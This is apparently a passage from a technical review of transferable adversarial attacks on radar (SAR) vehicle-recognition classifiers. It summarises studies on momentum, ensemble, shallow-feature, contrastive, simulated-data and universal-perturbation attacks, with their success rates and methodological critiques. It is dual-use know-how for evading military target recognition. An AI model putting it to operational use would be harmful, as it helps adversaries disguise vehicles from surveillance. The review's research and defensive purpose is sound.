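| Attack | Average success | Gain from the added part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard momentum attack | 54.4% | |
| With blended momentum | 65.8% | 11.4 points |
| With look-ahead and adaptive steps | 71.9% | 6.1 points |
| With random speckle | 77.2% | 5.3 points |

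Only the last part is specific to radar, and it supplied less than a quarter of the total gain. The rest came from general optimisation methods that would work equally well on photographs. The radar-specific part might have contributed more if it had been added first, when there was more room for improvement.

The study includes a rare test outside MSTAR, on FUSAR-Ship, a dataset of satellite radar images of ships. With four networks as the surrogate and the fifth as the victim, the complete attack averaged 74.0%, compared with 47.7% for standard momentum. The complete attack again did better, but the result is less precise because the test set held only 86 images and the networks classified only 68% to 73% of them correctly before the attack.

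### Attacking shallow features

The first layers of a network respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and different networks often learn similar ones. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore aimed their perturbations at these layers in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Shallow-Feature Attack on SAR Images*.

The attack first makes 30 copies of an image and blanks out a random 30% of the pixels in each. For every copy, it computes how strongly the surrogate's output depends on each feature at the surrogate's first pooling layer, where the network first condenses the image. Averaging over the copies suppresses dependencies that appear only with one particular set of pixels. The attack multiplies the average by the feature values to get a map of the important features, then changes the image until its map resembles that of an image from the target class. A second part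 of the loss pushes the final scores towards the target class and away from the true one.

The experiment used four surrogates and eight other networks as victims, with the armoured personnel carrier BTR60 as the target class. Lin and colleagues report an average gain of 3.73 percentage points over FGSM and its iterative and momentum versions, but their results for the individual pairs give a gain of about 2.9 points.

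| Method (one-step, iterative and momentum versions together) | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| FGSM family | 3.1% |
| Speckle-variant attack | 4.3% |
| Shallow-feature attack | 6.0% |

The shallow-feature attack nearly doubled a very low success rate, but even its best pair reached only 11.1%, the rate expected from random wrong answers. The perturbation budget may explain the low rates. Lin and colleagues set it to 1 without naming a unit. If that means one grey level out of 255, it is a sixteenth of the common limit of 16/255. The success rates are too low to show whether the method would keep its lead at that limit.

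One victim, a support vector machine trained on MSTAR, was not a neural network. The iterative version of the attack, with AlexNet as the surrogate, fooled it on 19.0% of images and the VGG11 network on 11.0%.

### Several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack sums the output scores of several surrogates and computes one perturbation against the combined scores. The earlier calculation, which split the gradient into common and private parts, suggests that this should help because using nine surrogates instead of one would raise the cosine with the victim's gradient from 0.30 to 0.49.

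In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, using nine surrogates together raised the average success rate of the standard momentum attack from 21.9% to 54.4%. Part of this gain comes from including the best surrogate without having to know which one it is, since choosing the best single surrogate for each victim would already give an average of 48.5%. Against ResNet18, InceptionV3 alone reached 65.5%, more than the ensemble's 52.0%. The ensemble added more with the improved attack, reaching 77.2%, compared with 63.9% for the best single surrogates.

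Lin and colleagues saw a much smaller gain, with their four-network ensemble raising the shallow-feature attack's average from 6.0% to 6.8%. They note that some earlier ensemble studies included the victim among the surrogates, which makes the attack partly white-box. Lin and colleagues excluded the victim, as did Wan and colleagues.

In *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR*, Su, Quan and colleagues combined ensembles with a series of image transformations. On MSTAR and MiniSAR, another radar dataset, the attack reduced the victims' average accuracy to 8.96%, an average improvement of 2.25% over other methods, or 5.56% for the more complex networks. When they also required a perturbation that an object detector would not detect, accuracy rose to 28.81% at a perturbation factor of 0.031 (about 8/255 if this is a per-pixel limit).

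### Targeted attacks and the classes that attract errors

*Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition* (2025) claims to be the first work on transferable targeted attacks against SAR classifiers, but both Du and colleagues and Lin and colleagues had published such tests in 2023. Its method borrows from contrastive learning, which trains networks to give similar outputs for related images and different outputs for unrelated ones.

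At each step, the attack compares the surrogate's scores for three kinds of image. The anchor, with scores $q$, is the current adversarial image. The positive example, with scores $k^+$, is the same adversarial image with a random crop of the clean image added to it. The negative examples, with scores $k_i^-$, are 50 random crops of other images. After scaling all the score vectors to the same length, the attack adds a small multiple of this loss to the usual targeted loss:

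$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k^+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k^+/\tau)+\sum_i\exp(q\cdot k_i^-/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$, here 0.1, controls how heavily the loss weights the most similar negative examples. The loss is small when mixing in the clean crop barely changes the scores, so it favours perturbations that affect the scores more than the underlying image does.

The surrogate was AMS-CNN, a small network designed for radar, and the victims were six general-purpose networks. With 1,000 images, perturbations limited to 16/255 and 20 steps, the contrastive attack reached the target class on AlexNet 17.9% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the ordinary iterative attack. Both are only slightly above the 11% expected from random wrong answers. Momentum barely helped, while randomly resizing and padding the image at each step helped noticeably, though less than the contrastive loss.

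The ordinary attack failed partly because its images clustered in one class, the BRDM2 armoured reconnaissance vehicle, whatever the intended target. Lin and colleagues report that Li and colleagues found the same clustering in 2021 with FGSM and other attacks from computer vision.

This concentration makes some targets easier than others. Lin and colleagues repeated their AlexNet-to-VGG11 attack with each class in turn as the target.

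| Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|
| BRDM2 | 11.48% |
| ZSU234 | 10.83% |
| BMP2 | 10.19% |
| 2S1 | 9.55% |
| ZIL131 | 6.99% |
| T72 | 6.73% |
| T62 | 6.72% |
| D7 | 6.34% |
| BTR60 | 5.71% |
| BTR70 | 5.71% |

BRDM2 again attracted the most images, at twice the rate of BTR60, the target in Lin and colleagues' main experiment. They suggest that the BTR carriers are hard targets because their plain rectangular shape has few distinctive details. The choice of target can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack does.

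### Vehicle, shadow or background

Many SAR attacks restrict the perturbation to the vehicle, the part of the scene an attacker could most plausibly alter. In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, Kim, Han and colleagues asked whether this restriction makes the perturbation overfit the surrogate. They used published outlines to divide each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and background, which they call speckle. They attacked a VGG16 surrogate with four methods, kept 100 images per class that fooled it, and tested these on seven other networks.

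| Region that the attack could change | Average transfer success |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | 4.88% |
| Shadow | 8.64% |
| Background | 33.32% |

Attacking the vehicle and its shadow together worked better than attacking either alone. For FGSM and PGD, with a budget of 8/255, attacks on the whole image beat attacks on the vehicle by about 61 percentage points. For Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, the gap was about 2 points. Both are designed to find the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so their images barely cross its decision boundary and often don't cross the victim's.

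These figures imply that attacks on the whole image averaged about 36.5%, hardly more than attacks on the background alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that perturbations confined to the vehicle overfit the surrogate. Their example images fit this explanation, since a perturbation of the vehicle changed VGG16's prediction but not AlexNet's.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the background is much larger than the vehicle. If the vehicle covers 1,000 pixels and the background 14,000, an attack on the background with the same limit per pixel can have an $L_2$ norm 3.7 times as large. Kim and colleagues report no test that gives each region the same total change, so they cannot separate the effect of overfitting from that of size. Size is a less convincing explanation for the smaller difference between shadow and vehicle.

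TAN is also evidence against a general rule, because its perturbations concentrate on the vehicle yet transferred better than standard perturbations spread across the whole image. TAN had no per-pixel limit, so it could change the vehicle strongly. A tight per-pixel limit may weaken attacks on the vehicle more than overfitting does.

The background result is consistent with the earlier suggestion that networks trained on MSTAR may rely on the same clues from the ground around the vehicles. Confirming this would require a victim network trained on images of the same vehicles on different ground.

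### Small, large and transformer networks

The studies disagree about which networks make good surrogates. In tests by Du and colleagues, small networks made poor ones. Momentum attacks computed on MobileNet and ShuffleNet reduced the victims' average accuracy to 59% and 65%, while those computed on the larger DenseNet121 and ResNet50 reduced it to 19% and 20%. Lin and colleagues concluded instead that perturbations transfer more easily from shallow networks to deep ones than the other way round, and DenseNet121 was the worst of their four surrogates. Lemeire and colleagues simulated radar reflectors placed around a vehicle and also found that perturbations from a small surrogate, AConvNet, transferred best. They fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than perturbations computed on AlexNet itself.

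The results of Wan and colleagues fit neither pattern. VGG16 and InceptionV3 were good surrogates, but the large ResNet50 was about as poor as the small MobileNet, so size alone evidently does not predict how well a surrogate will work.

The same pair of architectures can give very different results. Du et al. and Wan et al. both ran the momentum attack on MSTAR with ResNet50, InceptionV3 and MobileNet. The table gives Du et al.'s accuracies as success rates, computed with the earlier formula, $1-R/A$.

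| Surrogate and victim | Du and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to InceptionV3 | 82% | 21% |
| ResNet50 to MobileNet | 83% | 23% |
| InceptionV3 to ResNet50 | 66% | 38% |
| InceptionV3 to MobileNet | 59% | 31% |
| MobileNet to ResNet50 | 43% | 15% |
| MobileNet to InceptionV3 | 44% | 16% |

The budget cannot explain the gap, because Wan and colleagues allowed about 15/255 per pixel, roughly twice the typical change of 7/255 estimated earlier for Du and colleagues. The cause may be training, since Wan and colleagues randomly flipped, rotated and brightened their training images, while Du and colleagues mention only resizing. Such variation could make the networks more robust or lead them to rely on different features, but neither study tested this. Whatever the cause, transfer rates on MSTAR depend on choices that have little to do with the attack.

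Models can also differ in whether they are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, whereas a transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch influences the others. Wan and colleagues included PVTv2, a transformer, and MobileViTv2, a hybrid of the two designs.

| Direction of transfer | Standard momentum attack | Improved attack |
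|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 25% | 39% |
| Convolutional to transformer or hybrid | 16% | 38% |
| Transformer or hybrid to convolutional | 16% | 34% |

The difference in architecture hindered the standard attack equally in both directions but had little effect on the improved one. The transformer group contained only two networks, so the averages depend heavily on each. The hybrid was a much better surrogate than PVTv2.

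Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-PD*, designed an attack specifically for transformer surrogates. When it computes the gradient, it leaves out the path through the attention mechanism, which may reflect peculiarities of one network. It also uses momentum to avoid poor local peaks and drops random patches at each step. On MSTAR, its success rate averaged 68.82% against transformers and 67.14% against convolutional networks. The four older attacks compared averaged no more than 50% against transformers and less than 40% against convolutional networks.

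These rates are about twice those Wan and colleagues reported for transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. The two momentum experiments differed so much that the higher rates may be due as much to the networks and their training as to the attack. Still, across these results, a victim that shares its training images with the surrogate gains little lasting protection from having a different architecture.

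### How much the attacker already knows

The attacker in Du and colleagues' experiments has the victim's training images, although they describe the attack as working "without any prior knowledge" of the victim. Those images give the attacker the victim's list of classes and show the same individual vehicles on the same ground, imaged by the same radar from the same angles. The experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that an attacker who has the victim's training set does not need the victim's weights.

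Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) overstate what existing SAR attacks require when they write, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability With Intermediate Layer Feature Attack*, that these attacks need the network's structure, parameters and training data. Transfer attacks such as TAN do not need the victim's structure or parameters. The remark about training data is fair, and attackers often cannot obtain such data in practice.

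Su and colleagues used a somewhat stricter test, dividing MSTAR into one dataset for the attacker and another for the victim, with about 2,780 images each. Their attack still reduced the victims' average accuracy to 8.96%, so strong transfer does not require identical training images. However, dividing MSTAR separates the attacker's data from the victim's only slightly, because if the division was random, most images in one half have a near twin in the other.

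A proper test of the claim needs a surrogate trained on images that differ more from the victim's training images, such as the simulated images that roughly halved attack success for Peng and colleagues.

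## Experiments where the attacker has only simulated or different training data

An attacker without the victim's training images may be able to simulate replacements. A radar simulator takes a 3D model of a vehicle, calculates the echoes its surfaces would return, and forms an image from them. In 2024, Peng and colleagues studied an attacker that simulates images of its own vehicles to protect them. This attacker already knows the vehicles' shape and surroundings. It can estimate the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing direction from intercepted signals, or partly from the orbit if the radar is on a satellite.

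In synthetic-to-measured transfer, the surrogate model is trained only on simulated images, while the victim model is trained on measured images from a real radar.

### Paired simulated and measured images

The experiments use SAMPLE, a dataset that the US Air Force Research Laboratory released to help researchers train recognition systems with simulated data. It has 1,345 measured images, each paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. Its ten classes have between 96 and 178 pairs each, and every class is a single physical vehicle. Five of the classes (2S1, BMP2, BTR70, T72 and ZSU234) also appear in MSTAR. SAMPLE's images cover azimuths from 10° to 80°, about a fifth of the full circle, while MSTAR shows vehicles from all sides.

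Each simulated image differs from its measured twin because a simulator only approximates the real echoes and because the two kinds of image are processed differently. The difference is large enough to reduce a classifier's accuracy. Peng and colleagues trained three surrogates on the simulated images, and all three classified more than 99.9% of those images correctly. On the measured images, accuracy was 66.47% for ResNet-18, 58.29% for ResNet-34, and 45.58% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers.

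The eleven victim networks were trained on the measured images and ranged from the small AConvNet to VGG16 and two transformers. Before the attack, ten of them classified every measured image correctly and EfficientNet classified 99.78% correctly, so the success rate is nearly the same whether it is calculated over all images or only those first classified correctly.

For each pair $i$, the attacker runs an attack algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, such as PGD, on the simulated image and adds the resulting perturbation to the measured one:

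$$\delta_i=\mathcal{A}\big(f_s,\,x_i^{\text{sim}},\,y_i,\,\epsilon\big),\qquad \text{success if } f_v\big(x_i^{\text{meas}}+\delta_i\big)\neq y_i .$$

Here $f_s$ is the surrogate, $f_v$ the victim and $y_i$ the true class. The budget $\epsilon$ was 16/255 per pixel. All attacks were untargeted.

### How much success the attacker loses

Peng and colleagues ran six attacks twice, first with a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on the measured images and then with one trained on the simulated images. The table gives average success against the victim models.

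| Attack | Surrogate trained on measured images | Surrogate trained on simulated images | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.87% | 24.97% | 52% |
| Translation-invariant attack | 78.67% | 42.50% | 46% |
| Cross-domain generator (CDA) | 79.53% | 39.50% | 50% |
| Feature-based generator (BIA) | 79.01% | 41.09% | 48% |
| Universal perturbation (DF-UA) | 47.48% | 28.15% | 41% |
| Universal perturbation (CS-UA) | 47.99% | 25.69% | 46% |

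The best attack with measured data used a generator, as TAN does, and reached about 80%. With simulated data, the best result was 42.5%, from the translation-invariant attack. This attack smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels, which has about the same effect as averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image.

The two PGD averages cover slightly different sets of victims. When the surrogate is trained on measured images, attacking the ResNet-18 victim is a white-box attack, so Peng and colleagues exclude it from that average. Over the remaining ten victims, attack success fell from 51.9% to 25.5%, almost the same drop.

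As a baseline, uniform random noise within the same budget caused errors on 0.13% of images on average, and on no more than 0.97% for any victim. Gaussian noise caused fewer errors. A success rate of 25% is nearly 200 times the average for uniform noise, so the simulated images contain information about the victims' weaknesses.

Between the columns, the surrogate's training images change from measured to simulated, and the attacker also computes each perturbation on a simulated image instead of the measured image under attack. Peng and colleagues do not report the intermediate case, in which an attacker has intercepted the victim's current image but has no measured training set, so we cannot tell how much of the loss comes from the surrogate's training and how much from the starting image.

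### Differences between victims

The average also hides very different results for individual victims. These are the PGD success rates with the same two ResNet-18 surrogates.

| Victim | Surrogate trained on measured images | Surrogate trained on simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 55.32% | 11.30% |
| EfficientNet | 60.15% | 17.32% |
| RegNet | 57.03% | 18.07% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 53.09% | 18.59% |
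| ResNet-18 | (white-box) | 19.93% |
| VGG16 | 48.70% | 21.49% |
| AConvNet | 51.52% | 22.08% |
| Swin Transformer | 28.62% | 29.59% |
| Vision Transformer | 60.45% | 32.86% |
| DenseNet121 | 61.86% | 39.18% |
| ConvNeXt | 42.01% | 44.31% |

With simulated images, the attack's success rate fell by four fifths against MobileNetV2 but rose slightly against Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. Excluding the latter two models lowers the average from 56.0% to 22.6%. Whether a model is a transformer or a convolutional network does not explain the difference, since Vision Transformer became much harder to fool while ConvNeXt did not.

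The choice of surrogate also mattered. With ResNet-34, average success fell from 49.57% to 17.63%, while with ConvNeXt it fell only from 53.35% to 39.02%. However, much of ConvNeXt's average comes from two victims, the ConvNeXt trained on measured images and Swin Transformer, each of which it fooled about 81% of the time. Against the other nine, it averaged 29.6%. Sharing an architecture with the victim evidently does not guarantee success, because ResNet-18 fooled the ResNet-18 trained on measured images only 19.93% of the time.

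### The transferability estimation attack

Peng and colleagues then tried to recover some of the lost attack success without giving the attacker any measured data. Following the theory of gradient alignment, they wanted the surrogate's gradient on a simulated image to align with the victim's gradient on the matching measured image. The average cosine between the two gradients was already positive for most of the 1,345 pairs. For some it was negative, so a small step along the surrogate's gradient would tend to raise the victim's confidence in the true class.

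The attacker cannot calculate this cosine, since it needs both the victim and the measured image. The transferability estimation attack replaces it with two quantities that the attacker can calculate. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the original surrogate's loss at image $x$, and $g^*(x)$ the same gradient after some change to the surrogate. Let $n$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

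$$D=\cos\big(g^*(x+n),\,g^*(x)\big),\qquad M=\cos\big(g^*(x),\,g(x)\big),\qquad T=\tfrac12(D+M).$$

The noisy copy $x+n$ stands in for the measured image. A high $D$ means that the gradient keeps its direction when noise is added to the image, so it may also keep its direction when a measured image replaces the simulated one. Gaussian noise is a crude model of the difference between a simulation and a measurement, but it requires no knowledge of the measured data.

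Stability alone is not enough, because a linear classifier with two classes would have a perfect $D$ of 1 even if it had learned nothing about vehicles. Its gradient points along the same line everywhere. To guard against this, $M$ is higher when the surrogate has been changed but its gradients still resemble those it had before. The estimate of transferability, $T$, is the average of $D$ and $M$.

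The attack has three steps:

1. Starting from the network trained on simulated images, the attacker trains it for another 20 epochs (passes through the data) to minimise $L-\lambda D$. The classification loss $L$ keeps the network able to recognise the vehicles, and the second part rewards stable gradients. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.
2. The attacker freezes the weights and searches for the values of two design settings that make $T$ as large as possible.
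3. The attacker runs PGD or any other attack on the modified surrogate, still using only simulated images.

One of the two settings in step 2 controls the activation function, which the network applies to each number passing between layers. Most of these networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The attack replaces it with a smooth version:

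$$\text{Softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives a more gradual bend. At $\beta=3.25$, the value chosen for ResNet-18, the slope rises from 0.04 at $z=-1$ to 0.96 at $z=1$. Gradients computed through this function change less abruptly as the image changes.

The other setting concerns skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. If $h_i$ is the input to block $i$ and $r_i$ is the calculation within the block, the modified network computes

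$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\xi\,r_i(h_i),\qquad 0<\xi<1 .$$

An ordinary network has $\xi=1$, and a smaller value gives more weight to what passes straight through. For ResNet-18, the search gave a value of 0.75 after only 50 trials of Bayesian optimisation, in which earlier results guide the choice of values to try next.

The attacker also has to set the noise level without measured data. For fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues chose the level at which the original surrogate's $D$ was about 0.5, reasoning that the cosine is not very informative near its limits. For ResNet-18 this gave $\sigma=0.2$, or about 51 grey levels out of 255, roughly three times the largest change the attack may make to a pixel.

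To check the estimate, they tried 100 random combinations of $\beta$ and $\xi$ and compared $T$ with the true success rate against the victims. The correlation was 0.850 for the original ResNet-18 and 0.942 for the fine-tuned one. With $D$ alone, it was 0.616 and 0.774. The estimate is therefore a good guide to which settings suit a given network, but these correlations do not show that it can also help an attacker choose between architectures.

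### How much success the attack recovers

The table shows average PGD success as each part of the method is added. In the third column of numbers, the search maximises $D$ instead of $T$.

| Surrogate | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, search on $D$ | Fine-tuned, search on $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.97% | 35.07% | 38.75% | 47.36% |
| ResNet-34 | 17.63% | 31.19% | 43.06% | 46.10% |
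| ConvNeXt | 39.02% | 46.62% | 47.94% | 52.72% |

Every part helped on all three surrogates, although the relative gains varied. Peng and colleagues also compared the complete method with seven other ways of improving a surrogate, all developed for photographs. The best of these reached 32.13% with ResNet-18, 34.63% with ResNet-34 and 44.59% with ConvNeXt. Some hardly changed the original result or made it worse. Mild adversarial training, one of the seven, helped all three surrogates and raised ResNet-18's average to 30.50%.

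The final average of 47.36% is close to the 51.87% that PGD achieved with measured training images, but the two surrogates were effective against different models. Attacks from the enhanced surrogate fooled Swin Transformer 64% of the time, against 29% for the surrogate trained on measured images, and ConvNeXt 68% of the time, against 42%. The enhanced surrogate remained far behind on ShuffleNetV2 (30% against 53%) and MobileNetV2 (29% against 55%).

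PGD is also a weak basis for comparison because it does not make full use of measured data. With the stronger translation-invariant attack, the enhanced ResNet-18 reached 56.23%, while an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on measured images reached 78.67%. The method recovered a little over a third of the loss on this attack, compared with more than four fifths on PGD. An attacker with measured images could presumably enhance its surrogate too, which would widen the gap again.

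Choosing another network can bring a similar benefit. The translation-invariant attack succeeded 52.61% of the time with an ordinary ConvNeXt trained on simulated images, and the full enhancement raised this only to 58.34%. Still, the attacker would have had no obvious reason to choose ConvNeXt in advance, since it was the worst of the three networks at recognising measured images.

The enhancement also helped other kinds of attack, raising the cross-domain generator's success rate by 9.78 percentage points to 49.28% and improving an attack that adds artificial scattering points to the image. With ResNet-34 and the translation-invariant attack, the enhanced surrogate achieved a higher success rate at a perturbation limit of 16/255 than the original did at 24/255, so the attacker could use a limit one-third smaller.

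The results depend somewhat on chance. Over five runs, the enhanced ResNet-18 averaged 45.22% with PGD, about two points below the headline figure, and according to the notes to the released code, *S2M-TEA* (2024), results vary slightly with the random seed. Peng and colleagues kept $\lambda=1$, which gave more stable results, although $\lambda=10$ reached 56.31%. Their choice makes it less likely that they tuned the attack to the victim models, and the higher figure suggests that an attacker with simulated data could exceed 47%.

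### Recognising measured images better did not make attacks better

A network that recognises measured images after training only on simulated ones must have learned features common to both, so perturbing those features might also fool a victim trained on measured images. Peng and colleagues tested this idea with two standard ways of helping a network cope with measured data: adding Gaussian noise to the training images, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

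| Version of ResNet-18 | Accuracy on measured images | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.47% | 24.97% |
| With noise added in training | 90.91% | 17.56% |
| With dropout | 81.13% | 20.86% |
| Fine-tuned for stable gradients | 77.37% | 36.24% |
| Fine-tuned, then searched | 46.82% | 45.22% |

Noise produced by far the most accurate recogniser but the worst surrogate. The complete attack produced the best surrogate, although that model was the least accurate recogniser and misclassified more than half of the measured images. These errors no doubt arose partly because the search changed the activation function and skip connections without retraining the weights.

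Fine-tuning for stable gradients also uses noisy images, so the noise itself cannot explain the drop in attack success. Ordinary noise training teaches a network to assign the same label to the clean and noisy versions of an image, while fine-tuning teaches it to keep the same gradient direction for both. A network can keep its label constant even if its gradient changes greatly. Noise training may also have led the surrogate to rely on features that survive noise, while the victims, trained without noise, could use more fragile ones. Peng and colleagues did not test that explanation, but it would match the earlier finding that strong adversarial training makes a surrogate's gradients less like those of ordinary networks.

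They also plotted the networks' internal features in two dimensions, and the simulated and measured images lay closer together after fine-tuning and the search. They took this as a sign of better generalisation, but the searched network's fall in accuracy to 46.82% contradicts that. Simulated and measured features can overlap even when the network doesn't separate the classes correctly.

An attacker with a few measured images therefore could not choose the best surrogate by checking which network recognised them most accurately. A defender should not assume that simulations are harmless just because they are too poor to train a reliable recogniser.

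### Different subsets and degraded simulations

In the main experiments, every simulated image in the surrogate's training set has a measured counterpart in the victim's. To weaken this match, Peng and colleagues also trained surrogates on random subsets containing 70% of the simulated images, and victims on random subsets containing 70% of the measured ones. Transfer success fell, but the enhanced surrogates still consistently outperformed the original ones.

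This mismatch was mild. If the two subsets were drawn independently, about 70% of the surrogate's images were also in the victim's training set, and many of the rest would have closely resembled images there. The images also showed the same vehicles. The attacks still succeeded less often, which suggests that an attacker with truly different data would do worse. However, the drop may also have occurred because both networks had less training data. Separating the two effects would require a test with smaller but matching subsets.

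Lower simulation quality did less harm. Peng and colleagues multiplied the simulated training images by random speckle in one test and blurred them with a median filter in another. Neither change had much effect on the enhanced surrogates, and attack success rose slightly. They suggest that the simulation mainly needs to reproduce the vehicle's electromagnetic structure, meaning the arrangement of surfaces that produces the bright points.

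Their results are consistent with this view but do not test it directly, because speckle and blur change an image's texture without moving its bright points. An attacker's 3D model might have the wrong turret angle, missing equipment or inaccurate dimensions, and any of these errors would move the bright points. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* describes a way to study such errors in ordinary recognition, which is to shift the 3D model's corner points at random before simulating the images. Researchers could use the same procedure to measure how accurate an attacker's 3D model needs to be.

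### Later attacks across different data

In *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the transferability estimation attack. They kept its fine-tuning and its search over activation functions and skip connections, but added a round of training between the two. In this round, the surrogate learns from a generated set of substitute images with a uniform distribution, and an additional loss smooths its decision boundary. They report that the method transfers better than earlier ones across several attack algorithms and that each stage contributes to the improvement.

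In 2025, Wan and colleagues also used electromagnetic simulations in place of the victim's training data. They trained a small generator, TinyResNet, to produce an adversarial image in one pass by suppressing the features in a network's middle layers. An attention module, which gives some features more weight than others, is meant to reduce differences between kinds of data. They compared the attack with 13 others on five datasets of ground vehicles, ships and scenes, a much broader test than SAMPLE alone.

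On MSTAR, the method reportedly improved success across data domains by 43.74% to 48.88%. These figures could be percentage points or relative improvements. If they are percentage points, the success rate would be at least about 44%. If they are relative, success could have risen from 20% to about 29%, a much less serious threat.

*Towards data-free and model-agnostic black-box attacks against SAR-ATR* (Zhang, Li and Zhao, 2026) also addresses differences between the attacker's and the victim's data. Lemeire and colleagues cite it for using diversity in both the input images and the network's features to bridge such differences. An attacker might be able to combine this approach with fine-tuning the surrogate for stable gradients.

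### Which assumptions favour the attacker

The attacker in the SAMPLE experiments has no measured data but keeps other advantages. Probably the greatest is that each perturbation is computed from a simulated counterpart in the same pose. A perturbation computed for the wrong angle could miss the vehicle's bright points, which shift as it turns. In practice, an attacker would have to predict both the viewing angle and the vehicle's position within the victim's cropped image. Peng and colleagues leave errors in the viewing geometry, differences in the imaging algorithm and differences in object type to future work.

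The matching classes probably also help the attacker. The surrogate and victim distinguish the same ten vehicles, so a perturbation that moves an image towards the surrogate's nearest wrong class moves it towards a class that the victim also has. A fielded system might use different classes. If it had many more, an untargeted attack might be easier because there would be more wrong classes to reach, but the attacker would no longer know where the nearest boundary lay.

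Peng and colleagues also limited the attacker by using only one surrogate at a time. In experiments on MSTAR in 2024, Wan and colleagues found that using nine surrogates together more than doubled the success of a standard attack. Using several networks trained on simulated images might bring a similar gain. Better simulations could also help, although the speckle and blur tests make it doubtful that more realistic texture would add much.

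The effect of testing the victims on their own training images is harder to judge. Because the dataset is small, Peng and colleagues trained the victims on all 1,345 measured images and then attacked the same images. Training images usually lie far from a network's decision boundaries, so they should be harder to push across one than new images. This may be one reason random noise had almost no effect, unlike in the earlier MSTAR test of ShuffleNetV2. But the victims were trained on few images without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), so they may have learned fragile details that make them easier to fool than a well-trained system.

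Testing on new images would also count the victims' ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, because Peng and colleagues treat every misclassified image as a success. SAMPLE would allow a fairer test because its images cover elevation angles from 14° to 17°. Researchers could train the victims on some of these angles, attack images from the others, and report the errors the victims make without an attack.

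## Experiments with one perturbation for every image

The attacks on SAMPLE used a separate perturbation for each image, computed from a simulation of the same vehicle at the same angle. An attacker who wants to hide a vehicle from a passing radar may not know the angle in advance and cannot see the image the radar forms. A universal perturbation avoids both problems by using one pattern that causes errors on most images to which the attacker adds it. Because the pattern is fixed, the attacker can compute it long before the radar arrives.

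*Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022), which concerns a different type of radar, defines a universal perturbation $\delta$ by two conditions:

$$\|\delta\|_p\le\xi,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)\big)\ge 1-\rho .$$

Here $C(x)$ is the class that the model gives to image $x$, $\mu$ is the distribution of images, $\xi$ is the perturbation budget, and $1-\rho$ is the share of images on which the attacker wants to fool the model. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines the targeted version, in which the model must assign the perturbed images to one class that the attacker chooses.

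A fixed pattern has to be stronger than one made for a single image. Suppose a network's gradients at different images all have the same length, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.1. The best common direction is the average of all the gradients, and its cosine with each one is about $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32. In the earlier linear example, the universal pattern would then need to be about three times as long as an image-specific one.

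Averaging over images may also cancel some of the surrogate's peculiarities, which would help transfer. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) notes that universal perturbations have transferred better than image-specific ones across models and datasets. The SAMPLE results were less clear because, with simulated data, two universal attacks slightly outperformed PGD but did much worse than the translation-invariant attack.

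### Computing a pattern from many images, or from none

The original method, DeepFool-UAP, builds the pattern image by image. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it, the algorithm adds the current pattern to an image and computes the extra change needed to move that image across a decision boundary. It adds this change to the pattern, reduces the result if it exceeds the budget, and moves on to the next image. The process stops once the pattern makes the model misclassify the desired share of images.

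Later methods treat the pattern as something to train, much like the weights of a network. DF-UAP (dominant-feature universal adversarial perturbation) takes a batch of $m$ images and adjusts the pattern to raise their average loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

CosSim-UAP needs no labels. It chooses the pattern to minimise the cosine similarity between the network's scores for an image with and without the pattern. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* describes this as maximising the similarity, which must be a slip, because a blank pattern would already give the maximum.

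GD-UAP needs no images at all. It feeds the pattern itself into the surrogate and maximises the strength of the response at every layer:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\|l_i(\delta)\|_2$$

Here $l_i(\delta)$ is the output of layer $i$ and $K$ is the number of layers. The aim is to cause spurious activations strong enough to mask the network's response to the vehicle. Researchers call this method "data-free", but the attacker still needs a surrogate that someone has trained on data.

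### A surrogate trained on different vehicles

*An Empirical Study* is the most detailed test of universal perturbations on MSTAR. Its attacker trains surrogates on SARSIM, a public set of simulated images designed to resemble MSTAR. The makers of SARSIM used electromagnetic software to compute the radar echoes of 3D vehicle models, added shadows, thermal noise and three kinds of ground clutter (grass, road and a mixture), and formed images from the simulated signals.

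The researchers used ten SARSIM objects: two bulldozers, two cars, two Humvees, two tanks and two trucks. Each has 216 training images, taken every five degrees around a full circle with each kind of clutter. The surrogates classified between 92.8% and 96.6% of the simulated images correctly.

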